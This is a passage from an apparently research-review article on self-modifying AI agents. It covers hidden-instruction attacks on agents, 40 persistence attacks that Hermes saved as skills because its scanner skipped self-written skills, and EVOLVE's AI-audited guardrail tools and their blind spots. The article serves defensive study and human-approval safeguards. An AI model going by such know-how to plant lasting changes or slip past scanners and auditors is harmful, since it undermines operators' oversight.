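Agents that change themselves can also become more resistant to attack. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the files that guide their behaviour. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and attacked each model with 30 hidden instructions. All four resisted more attacks than before. For example, the number of successful attacks on Qwen3-32B fell from 16 to 10. Liu and colleagues link this to the amount of security discussion on Moltbook at the time, so agents that read other material might change for the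 worse. The experiment tested changes to written guidance, not to executable tools.

### OpenClaw and Hermes

The strongest evidence from Lin and colleagues comes from comparing OpenClaw with Hermes Agent. In OpenClaw, learning is optional, and a new capability stays in a queue until a person approves it. In Hermes, learning is built in, and a background process reviews the agent's conversations and writes new skills without human approval.

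Lin and colleagues tested agents running GPT-5 with 40 attacks, each meant to plant a lasting change in the agent. The background process in Hermes saved all 40 as skills. By default, Hermes's security scanner didn't check skills that the agent had written itself. When the researchers sent the same attacks through the ordinary installation route, where the scanner was on, it blocked one of the 40. OpenClaw saved none, because it held every one for approval.

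These results compare the two systems' rules for saving new skills. An attack counted as successful if its content stayed in the agent, whether or not it later caused damage. OpenClaw's perfect score also depends on the person reviewing the queued changes refusing them, and Lin and colleagues didn't test how carefully people read such requests. Even so, OpenClaw gave someone the chance to refuse all 40 changes, and Hermes did not. Lin and colleagues also report that Hermes had no version-controlled way to undo a skill after it had spread to other agents. If so, "ratchet" is a reasonable description of the version they tested.

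### Checking the tools that agents build

A person may not have time to read everything in the queue, so some researchers have another model check it. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a four-stage system that builds *guardrail tools*, programs that help judge whether another agent's actions are safe.

1. **Generation.** One agent reads the user's request and the planned actions, identifies the risk and writes a tool to check for it.
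2. **Reuse.** A second agent searches the library for similar tools and merges them with the new one.
3. **Audit.** An independent auditor, also an AI agent, examines the tool before EVOLVE can use it.
4. **Refinement.** EVOLVE repairs tools that fail the audit. If the planned actions are unsafe, it also revises the plan.

The audit was necessary because, on average, more than 20% of the new guardrail tools written with DeepSeek and GPT-4o had security vulnerabilities. Among GPT-4o's tools for internet-connected devices, the share was 50%. Auditing reduced the share of flawed tools from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek's programming tasks, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o's finance tasks. At the programming rates, a library of 207 tools, the size of UCT's, would contain about 17 flawed tools after auditing instead of 93.

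EVOLVE also judged actions more accurately than four existing guardrail systems, on three benchmarks and with four models. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed dangers and false alarms, was between 0.86 and 0.92. Most of this advantage seems to come from writing a safety check for the specific risk. When Yang and colleagues replaced that step with a fixed list of risks, F1 on one benchmark fell from 0.91 to 0.64. When they stopped EVOLVE from reusing old tools, it fell only to 0.89.

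Yang and colleagues also found that a model given a frozen copy of the finished library did better than one that relied on reasoning alone. A firm could therefore let a system like EVOLVE build its guardrails, then freeze the library and have a person read it before anyone depends on it.

The evidence for the audit is limited because a language model also decided which tools were flawed, using ten categories of known vulnerability, and it may overlook the same mistakes as the auditor. Such an audit would probably also pass `share_files`, since nothing is wrong with its code. Stopping that leak requires a check when the agent is about to upload the financial report, based on what the file contains and who will be able to open the link.
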